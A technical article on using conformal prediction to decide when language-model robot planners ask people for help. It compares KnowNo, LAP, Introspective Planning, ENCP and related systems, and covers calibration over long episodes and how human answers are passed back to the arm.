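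The calibration episodes show only what happens after correct steps, whereas a real robot may make a mistake and end up in a scene unlike any of them. Ren and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds. As long as the correct option is in the set, the robot either carries it out or gets it from the person, so it stays on the kind of path that the calibration episodes recorded. The first time the correct option is missing, the episode is counted as a failure whether or not the robot then makes a mistake, so later steps can't affect the guarantee.

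Some requests have more than one acceptable answer. "Bring me a cola" fits both Coke and Pepsi. Calibration then treats the highest-scoring acceptable option as the correct one. If the robot asks, the proof applies only if the person chooses that option, so the robot lists the options by score. In a longer task, each choice affects which later steps are acceptable, and the guarantee applies to the single path that takes the highest-scoring acceptable option each time. If Coke and Pepsi both clear the threshold, the robot still asks which one to bring, although either would do.

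### How often the robots asked

Ren and colleagues first tested KnowNo in a simulator, where an arm rearranged three blocks and three bowls in different colours. They made the requests ambiguous in three ways. Requests with attribute ambiguity used an unusual name for an object, such as "receptacle" for a bowl. Those with numeric ambiguity left out the exact number, as in "a few blocks". Those with spatial ambiguity asked for one object to go "next to" another without specifying which side the user had in mind. They ran each method 200 times on each kind of ambiguity, with a target of 85%.

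KnowNo came closest to the target overall. The most direct comparison is with Simple Set, which uses the same letter probabilities but adds options from most to least probable until their sum exceeds 1 − ε. In the rotten apple example, Simple Set would need three options to pass 85% (0.56 + 0.20 + 0.12 = 0.88), so it would ask, whereas KnowNo acts. Simple Set relies on the probabilities being accurate, and it missed the target in some settings. At certain success levels it also needed up to 24% more help than KnowNo, with the largest differences on the most ambiguous requests.

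Another baseline ran the model 20 times with different examples in the prompt and counted how often it picked each option. This did well at modest success levels but took 20 times as much computation. In some scenes none of the 20 runs picked the correct option, so only a threshold that accepted every option would have included it. Asking the model directly for a list of plausible options did worst, succeeding on only 35% of the spatial requests. Asking it whether it was certain worked well at some success levels, but the user could not choose the level, and the person being asked for help got no options to pick from.

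The simulator also shows how much the letters matter. Ren and colleagues ran the same conformal procedure with the probability of each whole phrase as the score, both raw and corrected for length:

| Ambiguity | Help rate with letters | Help rate with phrase probability | Help rate with length correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 18% | 32% | 36% |
| Spatial | 69% | 82% | 88% |
| Numeric | 79% | 100% | 100% |

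With phrase scores, the robot asked every time on the numeric requests, where the options varied most in length. Correcting for length didn't help, so length can't be the only problem. Ren and colleagues suggest that the multiple-choice format also makes the model's confidence more accurate.

Ren and colleagues then tested real robots. In one experiment, an arm sorted three toy foods at a time onto two plates according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which were in the prompt. In another, a mobile robot worked at an office kitchen counter with requests that included the two bowls. For Simple Set, they adjusted ε in simulation until its plan success matched KnowNo's, so that they could compare the help rates.

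| Robot | Method | Plan success | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting arm, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% of steps, 100% of trials |
| | never asks | 41% | 0% |
| Kitchen robot, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 67% |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 81% |
| | never asks | 62% | 0% |

These figures count correct plans, and fewer tasks were completed, mainly because the kitchen robot's movements sometimes failed.

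KnowNo asks fewer questions than the alternative, but still many. In the kitchen, asking 67 questions per 100 requests produced 25 more correct plans than never asking. Most of the other questions presumably confirmed what the robot already planned to do. The sorting arm asked for help in nearly every trial, even though its success target was only 75%. Ren and colleagues made many of the requests ambiguous on purpose, so a household with clearer requests would probably hear fewer questions. In a test with two arms, where every request was ambiguous, the robot asked in 92% of cases and reached a plan success rate of 84%.

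### What the guarantee assumes

The calibration argument needs very little from the language model, but it needs several things from the rest of the system:

- New requests must come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. A threshold from an office kitchen carries no guarantee in someone's home. Ren and colleagues imagine the robot collecting its calibration cases from its own user, who would state what she really meant each time. Labelling 400 cases took them about 1.5 hours for single steps and 4 hours for episodes.
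- The model, the prompt and the way of writing options must stay the same, since the calibration scores belong to that combination.
- The text must describe everything relevant in the scene. If the object detector misses the metal bowl, the model can't take it into account.
- The person must answer truthfully, and the low-level policy must succeed at the step it receives.

Even under these conditions, the guarantee holds only on average. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, a Coke and a Sprite are on the counter above two drawers, and the user says, "Put the soda in the drawer." Four of the five options put one of the sodas in the top or middle drawer, and the fifth was "an option not listed here". Only putting the Coke in the top drawer cleared the threshold, so the robot did that without asking, and it was what the user wanted. Ren and colleagues attribute the model's confidence to a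 bias towards top drawers. A user who meant the other drawer would have got the wrong result without being asked. Such errors are consistent with the guarantee as long as they stay within the 15%.

KnowNo's claim to minimize help also needs qualifying. Its prediction sets have the smallest possible average size only if the model's probabilities are accurate, and even then the smallest average size doesn't guarantee the fewest questions. The robot asks only when a set contains more than one option. If two requests produce sets of one and three options, it asks once, but if both produce sets of two, it asks twice, although the average size is the same. Ren and colleagues leave minimizing the number of questions to future work.

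### Improving the scores

Because the guarantee holds for any score, later researchers have mostly tried to reduce the number of questions by finding better scores. *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment* (Mullen and Manocha, 2024) returns to SayCan's idea of multiplying the language model's probability by an estimate of whether the step can work. LAP replaces SayCan's learned estimates with two that are much easier to obtain. The first is 1 if every object in the step is on the list of objects in the scene and 0 otherwise. The second is the probability that the language model answers "True" when asked whether the step is possible and safe.

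For the metal bowl, the second estimate should be low. If it were 0.05, the option's score would fall from 0.41 to about 0.02, and the robot would put the plastic bowl in the microwave without asking a question that has an obvious answer. But the safety prompt's worked examples include this case, with the answer "False", so this example isn't evidence that the method can recognize a new hazard.

With GPT-4 as the language model, LAP asked for help in 8.9% of simulated tasks at a success rate of 60%, compared with 30.1% for KnowNo. On a real robot in a kitchen, at a plan success rate of 70%, LAP asked in 42% of cases and KnowNo in 63%. The robot had no arm, so a person picked up whatever it chose. These success rates are well below the 85% that Ren and colleagues aimed for, although Mullen and Manocha report similar reductions in questions at most other success levels on the real robot. They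 compared curves produced by a wide range of thresholds and did not use calibration to set one. The results therefore show a better trade-off between questions and errors, but they carry no guarantee until someone calibrates the new score.

Mullen and Manocha (2025) presented a revised version, called LBAP, at the robotics conference IROS. The paper's title describes the approach as Bayesian inference. The figures above are from the 2024 version.

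Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, have the language model reason before it scores the options. They build a collection of 400 tasks in which people have marked the valid options and the model has written an explanation of why these are valid. For a new request, the software finds the three most similar tasks and adds their explanations to the prompt. The model writes its own reasoning and then assigns probabilities to the options, which conformal prediction uses.

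Liang and colleagues also measured things that success and help rates hide. Over-asking is the share of clear requests on which the robot asks anyway. Overstepping is the share of wrong choices among the cases in which the robot is certain. They tested 200 kitchen requests, with an emphasis on safety, using GPT-4 Turbo and a target of 85% for the calibrated methods:

| Method | Success | Help rate | Over-asking | Overstepping |
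|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| Introspective planning, calibrated | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Introspective planning, uncalibrated | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

KnowNo nearly met its target here, yet it asked for help with half of the clear requests and was wrong in more than a third of the cases where it didn't ask. Both results are compatible with 85% coverage, which is measured over all requests together. The 85% doesn't apply to the cases where the robot acts on its own, though someone who hears that it is "85% reliable" may well assume so.

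Adding the explanations cut over-asking from 51.3% to 6.4%, a much larger change than the drop in the overall help rate. The robot's questions moved from clear requests to ambiguous ones. The robot was certain of an unsafe action in 1.5% of cases, compared with 1.0% for KnowNo, but on 200 requests that is a difference of one case.

The last row weakens the case for conformal prediction. When the model listed the options it considered valid, without any threshold, it did better on every measure in the table except the help rate, and it asked only slightly more often than the calibrated version. Liang and colleagues point out that this method has no guarantee, which is true in the sense that nobody can set its error rate in advance. But by an ordinary binomial calculation, 193 successes in 200 independent test cases support a success rate of at least about 92% with 99% confidence, provided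 that new requests resemble the test cases. Conformal prediction needs the same condition. Its advantage is that the user can choose the target and the threshold adjusts, even for a much weaker model, whereas the reliability of a direct answer depends entirely on the model.

Another approach is to train the model itself. Ren and colleagues tried this with GPT-3 and found that it overfitted even with thousands of examples, and Mullen and Manocha's fine-tuned GPT-3.5 did worse on kinds of ambiguity that were missing from its training data. *CoFineLLM* (2025) designs its fine-tuning for conformal prediction and forms its prediction sets by KnowNo's procedure. Yin et al. (2025), in *Towards Reliable LLM-Based Robots Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation*, train small networks on the language model's internal features to estimate separately how clear and how familiar a task is. They report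 that the combined estimates match execution outcomes more closely than those of existing methods. Separate estimates could help a robot decide whether to ask the user, since a question can clear up an ambiguous request but won't make an unfamiliar task familiar.

KnowNo's language model needs a description of the scene as input. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies the same quantile rule to a vision-language model, which can process images of the scene directly.

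## Turning subtask predictions into options that can be calibrated

KnowNo's rule needs a short list of options with a score for each, but Hi Robot and π0.5 output a single phrase. To use the rule with either system, an engineer has to find out what else the model could have written, score those alternatives, and decide when the robot should consult them. Neither system's paper describes doing this, so the argument for each method has to rely on the design of the two systems and on experiments with other robots.

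### Scoring a fixed list of commands

The subtask labels in the training data already form a list of options. Shi and colleagues put the most common labels in GPT-4o's prompt, but this doesn't force a model to choose from them. An engineer with access to the token probabilities of Hi Robot's own high-level policy could instead score every label on the list, as SayCan did, so that the arm would only receive commands that appear in its training data.

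Phrase scores multiply the probabilities of the tokens, so they favour short commands. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a command of four tokens scores 0.66 and one of nine tokens scores 0.39. In the simulator experiments by Ren and colleagues, scoring phrases instead of option letters enlarged the average prediction set from 1.18 to 1.33 options on attribute requests, from 2.23 to 2.50 on spatial ones and from 2.17 to 4.06 on numeric ones. The increases were larger where option length varied more, with a variance of 1.52 for attribute requests, 2.81 for spatial ones and 8.51 for numeric ones.

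Length may matter less for Hi Robot. Ren and colleagues used a general-purpose language model, which spreads its probability over many possible continuations of a sentence. Hi Robot's high-level policy was trained on a much narrower set of labels. It has probably learned that "bowl" nearly always follows "pick up the plastic", and a token with a probability close to 1 hardly lowers the product of token probabilities.

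Hi Robot's spoken replies cause a different problem. A reply's tokens shouldn't count towards the command's score, but leaving them out isn't enough if the reply comes first. Once the model has written "Sure, I'll get the plastic bowl", the command to get the metal bowl will score close to zero, however uncertain the model was before the reply. The engineer would have to score the commands without a reply and generate the reply afterwards.

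A list also needs an entry, "an option not listed here", for steps it leaves out. Scoring this entry as 1 minus the total probability of the listed commands would overstate it, because the remainder includes rewordings of those commands. If "pick up the plastic bowl" scores 0.30 and "pick up the metal bowl" scores 0.25, much of the remaining 0.45 may belong to phrases like "grab the plastic bowl".

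### Sampling commands and merging them

The engineer can also sample many commands from the high-level policy and group them by meaning. Ren and colleagues describe an earlier method by Kuhn and others that does this with a language model's answers, then measures how widely the probability is spread over the groups. The share of samples in each group could serve as that group's score for conformal prediction.

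Suppose the high-level policy writes 20 commands for "place the bowl in the microwave", and the plastic bowl is white:

| Sampled command | Count | Group |
|---|---|---|
| pick up the metal bowl | 7 | metal bowl |
| pick up the plastic bowl | 6 | plastic bowl |
| grab the plastic bowl | 3 | plastic bowl |
| pick up the white bowl | 2 | plastic bowl |
| pick up the bowl | 2 | unclear |

The most frequent command before merging involves the metal bowl, with 7 of the 20, but after merging the plastic bowl leads by 0.55 to 0.35.

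The merging step can merge too little or too much. If it treats "grab" and "pick up" as different actions, the robot may ask a question and offer two answers that mean the same thing. If it merges the commands for the two bowls because both mention a bowl, only one option remains and the robot acts without asking. Comparing the text alone can't show that the white bowl is the plastic one. "Pick up the bowl" belongs to neither group and should never be sent to the arm.

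Sampling can also miss the right command. A command with a probability of 0.05 is absent from 36% of batches of 20 samples. Adding up the phrase probabilities in each group gives a finer score than counting samples, but it doesn't help with a command that was never sampled. If the right command is missing in too many calibration cases, the threshold drops to zero, as it could with the method compared with KnowNo that ran the model 20 times.

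### Writing multiple-choice options

Ren and colleagues present KnowNo's multiple-choice format as a more efficient way to get distinct meanings than sampling many phrases and grouping them by meaning. Hi Robot's high-level policy probably could not use this format, because Shi and colleagues trained it to output commands and replies, and nothing in that training involves choosing a letter. π0.5 is more likely to be able to use it, since Black and colleagues kept question answering from the web in the last stage of its training. An engineer could also have a separate model score the options, but the scores would then reflect that model's confidence and have little bearing on the command that the robot was about to follow. Conformal prediction would still be valid if the robot chose only from the separate model's options, but that model would then in effect be the high-level policy, a role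 in which GPT-4o did badly.

Even a good option generator produces some options that don't fit the robot. In one of Ren and colleagues' scenes, the kitchen has a top drawer and a middle drawer, and the request is to put the Coke in the drawer. One option puts it in the "bottom drawer". Another is just "pick up the coke", which is also the first step of the options for the top and middle drawers, so a person who wants the Coke in the top drawer could reasonably accept either that option or the top-drawer one. For Hi Robot or π0.5, every option should be a single step of the size the low-level policy learned.

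The most promising design is probably a mixture in which the robot's high-level policy supplies the candidates, software merges them and replaces each with the closest label from the training data, and the engineer adds the unlisted option. A candidate with no close label also goes under the unlisted option, since the arm may not be able to carry it out. For a policy that handles only one kind of task, such as making sandwiches, the fixed list is simpler and may well be enough.

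### Options drawn from the image

If the options are places in the image, it no longer matters whether a phrase calls the bowl white or plastic. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses such options for a robot that has to find the object a person means. An object detector marks candidate regions, and a vision-language model predicts whether each one matches the request.

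Zhang and colleagues estimate probabilities by looking at labelled past cases that resemble the present one and counting how often the vision-language model was right. They don't use the model's own probabilities because many such models don't reveal any, and when a model confuses two objects, its probabilities may be just as unreliable. Each past case receives three weights of the form exp(−10d), where d is its distance from the new case in the wording of the request, in the match between words and image, or in appearance. They multiply the three weights, so a case counts for much only if it is close in all three respects. A further correction makes the probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 70% of regions with a probability of 0.7 are correct.

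Conformal prediction sets a threshold on these probabilities, and the robot asks about the remaining regions one at a time until the person confirms the target. With simulated answers, this method was more accurate than KnowNo whatever the limit on questions. Zhang and colleagues also ran 70 trials on a real Fetch robot, where policies that used the probabilities did significantly better than GPT-5.1 deciding on its own. They describe these policies as heuristic or model-based, so the robot trials are better evidence for the probabilities than for the conformal sets.

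A region identifies only the object. "Pick up the bowl" and "push the bowl aside" refer to the same region, so the action still has to come from the command. The right region can also be missing, because the method relies on a detector to propose every plausible target.

π0.5 offers a way to combine regions with sampled commands, since it learned to output boxes around relevant objects before naming the subtask. If it can also do so at run time, software could merge two commands when they name the same action and their boxes overlap. "White bowl" and "plastic bowl" would fall into the same group without any comparison of the words. Zhang and colleagues treat two boxes as the same object when their overlap is at least half of the area that they cover together, which would be a sensible starting point.

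### Six hundred decisions in ten minutes

Black and colleagues report that π0.5 can clean a kitchen or bedroom for 10 to 15 minutes from a single request. If its high-level step ran once a second, like Hi Robot's, it would make 600 decisions in ten minutes. Suppose the right command should be in the prediction set every time in 85% of episodes. If the misses were independent, the miss rate m for each decision would have to satisfy

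> (1 − m)⁶⁰⁰ = 0.85

so m would be about 0.00027, or one miss in 3,700 decisions. With only 20 decisions, one for each change of subtask, m could be about 0.008, or one in 124.

Calibrating single decisions to the stricter rate would take at least 3,692 labelled cases. With fewer cases, the required position in the sorted list of scores lies beyond the last score, and the robot has to keep every option. For the looser rate, 123 cases are enough.

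Neighbouring decisions are strongly correlated, however. While the arm reaches for a bowl, the request stays the same and the images barely change, so a model that ranks the metal bowl first now will probably still rank it first a second later. Suppose a ten-minute task has 20 subtasks of 30 seconds each, and the decisions within each subtask are either all right or all wrong. The 600 decisions then give only 20 chances to fail, and a miss rate of 0.008 per decision would be low enough.

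Decisions from the same recording depend on each other, so the calibration data is less useful than its size suggests. Seven ten-minute recordings contain 4,200 decisions, which satisfies the formula, but they cover only seven requests, and a person labeling them mostly sees the same few situations repeatedly. The proof behind the threshold also requires the new case to be interchangeable with the calibration cases, and a frame from a new kitchen is not interchangeable with 600 frames from an old one.

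KnowNo's episode score, taken from the least confident step, avoids this problem but works poorly when the robot makes one decision a second. Suppose motion blur, or a gripper that briefly hides the bowl, pushes the right command's score below 0.05 in one frame out of 1,000. Such a frame would appear in 2% of episodes with 20 decisions, but in 45% of episodes with 600. To meet a target of 85%, the threshold would then have to fall below 0.05, and the robot would ask about far-fetched options for the whole ten minutes.

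Transitions between subtasks cause a similar problem. An annotator may mark the end of "pick up the plastic bowl" a second after the model has moved on to "put the plastic bowl in the microwave". Both commands are acceptable during that second, but the model may give the labelled one a very low score. Unless the labels allow both, the threshold for the whole episode may depend on the annotator's timing.

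### ENCP and episodes of different lengths

*ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) calibrates whole episodes for robots that follow directions through a building, such as "enter the second door". At each viewpoint, the navigation model either moves to a reachable viewpoint or stops. Routes differ in length, and the number of options changes along the way, as it would in a household task.

ENCP takes one score from each route, the highest nonconformity score of any correct action on it. This is KnowNo's least confident step in another form, as Feliren and colleagues acknowledge, but they prove the guarantee for episodes of any length. They also adjust each score for the model's confidence at that step. In the simplest version, an action a with probability p(a) has the score

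> s(a) = (1 − p(a)) / (2 − p_max)

where p_max is the probability of the model's favourite action. With a calibrated limit q̂ on this score, an action stays in the set if

> p(a) ≥ 1 − q̂ × (2 − p_max)

Suppose q̂ is 0.6. If the most likely option has a probability of 0.95, any other option needs at least 0.37 to be kept, so only the most likely one remains. If the most likely option has a probability of 0.44, the others need 0.06. The robot can therefore proceed without asking at easy steps and still consider many options at hard ones, which KnowNo's single cut-off doesn't allow.

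A confident mistake can undo this advantage. If the favourite has 0.95 and the correct action has 0.03, the correct action's score is 0.97/1.05, or about 0.92. If enough calibration routes contain a step like that, q̂ may be about 0.92 too. Every option then stays in the set whenever the favourite has less than about 0.92.

Feliren and colleagues calibrated in some buildings and tested in others. They compared ENCP with ordinary conformal prediction, which pools the steps of all routes as if they were separate cases. These are the results for one navigation model, DUET, using the score above:

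| Target | Steps covered, pooled | Average set, pooled | Steps covered, ENCP | Average set, ENCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.4% | 2.6 | 96.5% | 6.7 |
| 80% | 72.9% | 1.4 | 93.6% | 6.1 |
| 70% | 60.8% | 1.0 | 89.7% | 5.2 |

At a target of 70%, the pooled method kept about one option per step, so a robot using it would almost never ask. ENCP met every target, but with much larger sets of options. The test buildings were new, so the comparison can't show how much pooling hurt the results and how much the change of building did.

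The guarantee applies to whole routes. When Feliren and colleagues drew calibration and test routes from the same pool, the share of fully covered routes stayed within 0.17 percentage points of the target on average. In new buildings, the share fell below the target in all but one of the model and dataset combinations they plotted.

They also simulated asking for help, using software that knew the map and the goal and always answered correctly. Without help, DUET reached its goal on 71.2% of routes. When it asked at every set with more than one option, it reached 98.8%, at an ask rate of 68.7%. Asking only at sets of more than eight options gave 91.1%, at an ask rate of 32.3%. That may be a worthwhile trade-off, but the robot then follows its top-ranked option even when the set contains eight, so the coverage guarantee no longer limits its errors.

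ENCP could work with a hierarchical VLA once software turns the commands into a finite list. Feliren and colleagues tested it only on navigation, and its score would still come from the worst of 600 frames.

### Asking only when the subtask changes

The more effective remedy is to reduce the number of decisions. The high-level policy can keep running every second, but the robot carries on as long as the new command means the same as the current one. The software computes a prediction set, and asks a human if necessary, only when the meaning changes.

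How much this saves depends on how long the subtasks last. Twenty changes in ten minutes means one every 30 seconds, which is plausible for commands like "put the plate in the sink". But the labelled skills in Hi Robot's training data mostly last one to three seconds. At that rate, a ten-minute task has at least 200 changes, and if errors are independent, the allowed miss rate is about 0.0008 per change. An engineer could group these short skills into longer steps and have the robot ask only about those.

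Under this rule, the robot checks its options only when the high-level policy outputs a new command. It therefore won't ask a question if the policy keeps repeating "pick up the plastic bowl" after the bowl is in the gripper, or doesn't react when the user says "leave it alone". To catch these cases, the software could also check the options whenever the user speaks and whenever a subtask takes much longer than usual. The rule can also produce too many questions, because a command that flips back and forth between the two bowls triggers a new one at every flip. Waiting until the same new command has appeared twice in a row would prevent most of these questions but add a second's delay.

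Calibration has to follow the same rule. For each episode, the engineer replays the images through the high-level policy, records when it would have consulted its options, and takes the lowest score the correct command received at those moments. An episode in which the policy missed a necessary change should count as a failure and score zero. Otherwise the threshold would be based only on the decisions the policy detected, and the promised 85% would not cover those it missed.

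### Who labels the calibration episodes

For each simulated case, Ren and colleagues drew a goal at random and then a request that described it, sometimes vaguely, so they knew the right answer without asking anyone what the user meant. When the request was to put the Coke in the drawer, each of the two drawers was equally likely to be the goal. A real household may use the top drawer nine times out of ten, and a threshold calibrated on the random cases may not suit that household.

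The hand-labelled recordings that trained Hi Robot and π0.5 are a poor source of calibration data because the models have already learned from them and will be unusually confident about the labels. Recordings kept out of training avoid that problem, but they still show scenes produced by a person controlling the arm, without the robot's own dropped bowls and second attempts. Black and colleagues also restricted the robot recordings for the last stage of training to successful episodes below a certain length. Calibrating on a similar selection would leave out the long, messy episodes in which the high-level policy is probably least certain.

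π0.5's verbal instructions are a better model. Because the robot's own low-level policy carried out the expert's commands, the recordings contain the scenes that follow from correct commands and the robot's real movements. KnowNo's proof requires calibration episodes of this kind. An engineer would need new ones that played no part in training.

The expert can't supply every label, though, because only the user knows which bowl she wanted. The user could say what she meant after each request, and the expert could then choose the matching command. When several commands are equally good, the labels should include all of them, or the threshold may fall unnecessarily.

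Collecting 400 ten-minute episodes takes 67 hours of robot operation. At 20 decisions per episode, there are 8,000 decisions to label, which would take about 30 hours at the pace of Ren and colleagues' single-step labelling. At one decision per second, there are 240,000, which would take about 900 hours at the same pace. Video is probably slower to label than their short text descriptions.

Data from other sources can replace some of this work, but only for the scores. Zhang and colleagues measured how well their probabilities ranked the right regions above the wrong ones, on a scale where 100 is perfect. On one robotics test set, the model Molmo reached 44.4 without their method, 66.6 with past cases from the same dataset, and 58.8 with a varied collection of everyday photographs. When they used the robotics cases for a set of ordinary photographs, the result was 69.3, compared with 69.5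 without the method, so unsuitable cases barely affected the ranking. They could still reduce coverage, because a threshold set on one kind of scene may be too high for another.

### Why retraining can void the threshold

In KnowNo's two-bowl scene, further training might change the scores from 0.44 and 0.41 to 0.85 and 0.12. The robot would then stop asking under the old threshold of 0.21, even if the model were no better at telling which bowl the user meant. A new camera, command list or merging rule can have the same effect.

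When only the high-level policy changes, the engineer can usually keep the old episodes, run their stored images and requests through the new model, and compute a new threshold. This works best if the labels record meanings, such as "the plastic bowl", rather than letters, because option B may be something else in the new model's list.

Retraining the low-level policy is harder to handle. In Hi Robot the two stages are separate networks, so the high-level policy still gives the same scores for the same images. But the new low-level policy may hold a bowl differently, drop it less often or leave it in another place, and the high-level policy will then receive different images. The new low-level policy may also fail at a command that used to work, which changes which next step should be labeled correct. The stored images don't reflect these changes, so the engineer needs new episodes from the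 retrained robot.

In π0.5, a single network generates both the commands and the motions. Training it to grasp better can also change the probabilities of its commands, so the engineer should assume that any retraining requires new scores and new episodes.

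## What the human is asked and how the answer reaches the robot

Suppose the threshold leaves two commands in the prediction set, "pick up the plastic bowl" and "pick up the metal bowl". The robot has to ask a person to choose, wait for the reply, and turn it into something the low-level policy can follow. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that all of these steps succeed.

### From prediction set to question

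Ren and colleagues preferred questions that sound closer to ordinary speech than a list of the options read aloud. If the sorting arm's set contains two options, putting the peanut butter on the blue plate or on the green plate, simple rules can turn them into "Do you like peanut butter or not?" For the kitchen robot and the two-armed robot, Ren and colleagues prompted the language model to write the question from the set.

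A question like the one about peanut butter is easier to answer, but the software has to work out that "yes", which isn't one of the options, means the blue plate. Someone who likes peanut butter but is sorting food for a guest could answer truthfully and get the wrong plate. A language model may also leave out an option when it writes the question. If the question mentions only two of the three bowls in the set, the person may never hear the right one. Reading the options from a template sounds stiff but avoids both problems.

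The person can pick an option or, if the set includes "an option not listed here", name the step herself. If the set doesn't cover the step she wants, KnowNo requires her to halt the robot. Halting counts as a failure under the guarantee, though a fairly harmless one, since no bowl has gone into the microwave. In a real kitchen she would probably say "neither, use the glass one", and the software could accept that too, but the low-level policy may not be able to carry out a step she made up.

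*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) presents evidence that people can use prediction sets effectively when choosing an answer. The robot's user usually has an easier job than someone who needs a set to help find the answer, because she already knows which bowl she meant.

### What the arm does in the meantime

KnowNo asks before it starts a step, so the arm stays where it is. A robot that produces action chunks may still have up to a second of motion left when it asks a question. *Ask-to-Clarify* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that suspends its motor control loop as soon as it detects an ambiguous request.

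A robot can stop to ask a question when its gripper is empty, but not while it is tilting a jug over a glass. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) notes that a question can delay the task long enough to change whether the robot can still recover. An engineer could have the robot finish pouring or put the jug down before it asks.

The scene can also change while the robot waits for an answer. Someone may have put the metal bowl away by the time the user says "the metal one", so the robot should take new images before it moves. The robot in *Ask-to-Clarify* checks after the dialogue that the target is present and refuses if it is missing. If nobody answers, the safest rule is for the robot to stay stopped, because choosing the highest-scoring option would mean acting on the same guess that the threshold had just ruled out.

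### Two return paths

Someone asks for a cup, and there is a blue one and a white one on the counter. The robot asks which, and she says, "The blue cup, and hold it by the handle." Her answer can reach the arm in two ways:

> Direct: answer → subtask command → motion
>
> Through the request: answer → request → high-level policy → subtask command → motion

Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Yell At Your Robot*, use the direct path in a system called YAY Robot. While a person is correcting it, her words replace the output of the high-level policy:

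> with a correction: π_L(a | o, ℓ_user)
>
> otherwise: π_L(a | o, ℓ_H)

Here π_L is the low-level policy, o the observation, a the motion, ℓ_user the person's words and ℓ_H the high-level policy's command. This can work with free-form phrases because the training data contained about 1,200 different ones for a bag-packing task alone. If the low-level policy has learned only "pick up the blue cup", the software must either send it an unfamiliar sentence or cut the part about the handle.

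On the other path, the high-level policy receives the whole conversation and chooses a command again. It could output "pick up the blue cup by the handle" if its training labels included such phrases. Otherwise it will probably output "pick up the blue cup", and the detail about the handle is lost at this step instead. In Hi Robot and π0.5, the low-level policy never receives the request, so it can't recover the detail, and the arm may take the cup by the rim even though the command on the screen is correct. In π0.7, the motion model also receives the overall task and sometimes a picture of the intended grasp, either of which could convey the detail.

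Software could at least compare the answer with the command and tell the user what the command leaves out: "I can get the blue cup, but I can't choose how to hold it." If the cup is full of hot tea, she may prefer to fetch it herself.

The two paths also differ in how long the answer lasts. Hi Robot's high-level policy runs again after a second, and if the request is still only "bring me a cup", it may switch to the white one. Adding the answer to the request helps, but the policy still makes a new choice and could get it wrong. KnowNo's proof requires the robot to carry out the option that the person picked. An engineer can use both paths by making the chosen option the command immediately and adding the full answer to the request for later decisions.

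### Robots that learned to ask from examples

Hi Robot can talk without any of these mechanisms. The vision-language model that generated its training requests also generated the replies it learned to give, including confirmations, clarifications and responses to errors. For example, when a user says that she is lactose intolerant and wants a sandwich, a suitable reply is "Sure, I won't put cheese on it."

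A speech program plays the reply while the command goes to the arm. Shi and colleagues describe no step in which the arm waits, so the robot could ask whether the user wants the KitKat while already reaching for it. Whether it asks at all depends on the invented dialogues, not on a calibrated threshold.

The robot in *Ask-to-Clarify* waits for the human's answer before it acts. Its planner, a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters, was trained on 1,150 invented dialogues to output one marker when a request is ambiguous and another when it is clear. When a request is ambiguous, the planner asks a question, adds the answer to the dialogue and checks again whether the request is clear. Once it is, the planner writes a refined version, such as "put the apple on the plate", and a separate motion model carries that out.

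Lin and colleagues tested 11 tasks with 20 trials each, and the robot completed 82.7% of the trials. π0, fine-tuned on the same tasks and given the correct instruction from the start, completed 79.1%. The difference of eight trials in 220 could easily be chance, but it suggests that the dialogue did little to lower the robot's success rate. That rate also barely changed when the robot received the correct instructions directly.

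All of those tasks began with an ambiguous request, so the result doesn't show how often the robot would ask for clarification when a request was already clear. The planner asks whenever the ambiguity marker is generated, and the owner has no setting for accepting more questions in exchange for fewer mistakes, or the reverse.

Lin and colleagues also found that when motion training was allowed to change even part of the planner, the robot lost its ability to resolve ambiguous requests by asking and failed completely. They avoided this by freezing the planner before motion training. π0.5, which uses one network for words and motions, could lose the ability in the same way.

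Prompting an existing model to decide when to ask seems even less reliable. Pathak and Krishna gave six open vision-language models pictures of failed robot tasks and a list of possible causes. In three of the six combinations of model and failure type they examined, the models chose "cannot be determined" 78–100% of the time when it was last on the list and 0–6% of the time when it was first. In a separate test, the models' rate of asking for help did not respond to a fourfold change in the stated cost of a question.

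### Corrections that people volunteer

A person can also speak up without being asked. While Hi Robot was clearing a table, a user said "that's not trash", and the robot put down the bowl it had picked up. The high-level policy can work out what "that" refers to because it also receives camera images, which show what the gripper is holding. After an interruption such as "leave it alone", the user can signal when the robot may return to its earlier task.

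YAY Robot relies on spoken corrections, in which the user says "stop" and then something like "move to the left". In 20 trials per task, these corrections raised success rates by 25 to 50 percentage points at different stages of packing a bag, by 30 to 45 points for making trail mix and by 15 to 25 points for cleaning a plate. Shi, Hu and colleagues then trained the high-level policy on the recorded corrections, and most of the improvement remained without human help.

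The people who gave the corrections had no background in robotics, but operators from the same group had also collected the training data, so they probably knew which phrases worked. A new owner would have to learn this.

Volunteered corrections can catch mistakes that the robot would never ask about. If the robot is confident about the metal bowl, its prediction set contains one option and it asks nothing, but a person watching can still object. Corrections can also deal with a bad grasp, which no choice between commands would fix. But somebody has to be watching, and the correction usually comes after the arm has started to move. A delay of two seconds may be too long if the robot is pouring nuts next to the bag. Shi, Hu and colleagues allowed for the delay by also saving the two seconds before each interruption.

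### How many questions people put up with

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) compared volunteered help with requested help. Twenty people, mostly novices, supervised a four-legged robot exploring outdoors while also checking the objects it had detected. They could help the robot at any time by placing a waypoint on a map. Each person did one ten-minute session without alerts, one with alerts from fixed rules (for example, when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds), and one with alerts from a learned policy. The learned policy tended to ask when the robot was unlikely to make progress alone and a person was likely to help.

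| | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Reported workload | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |

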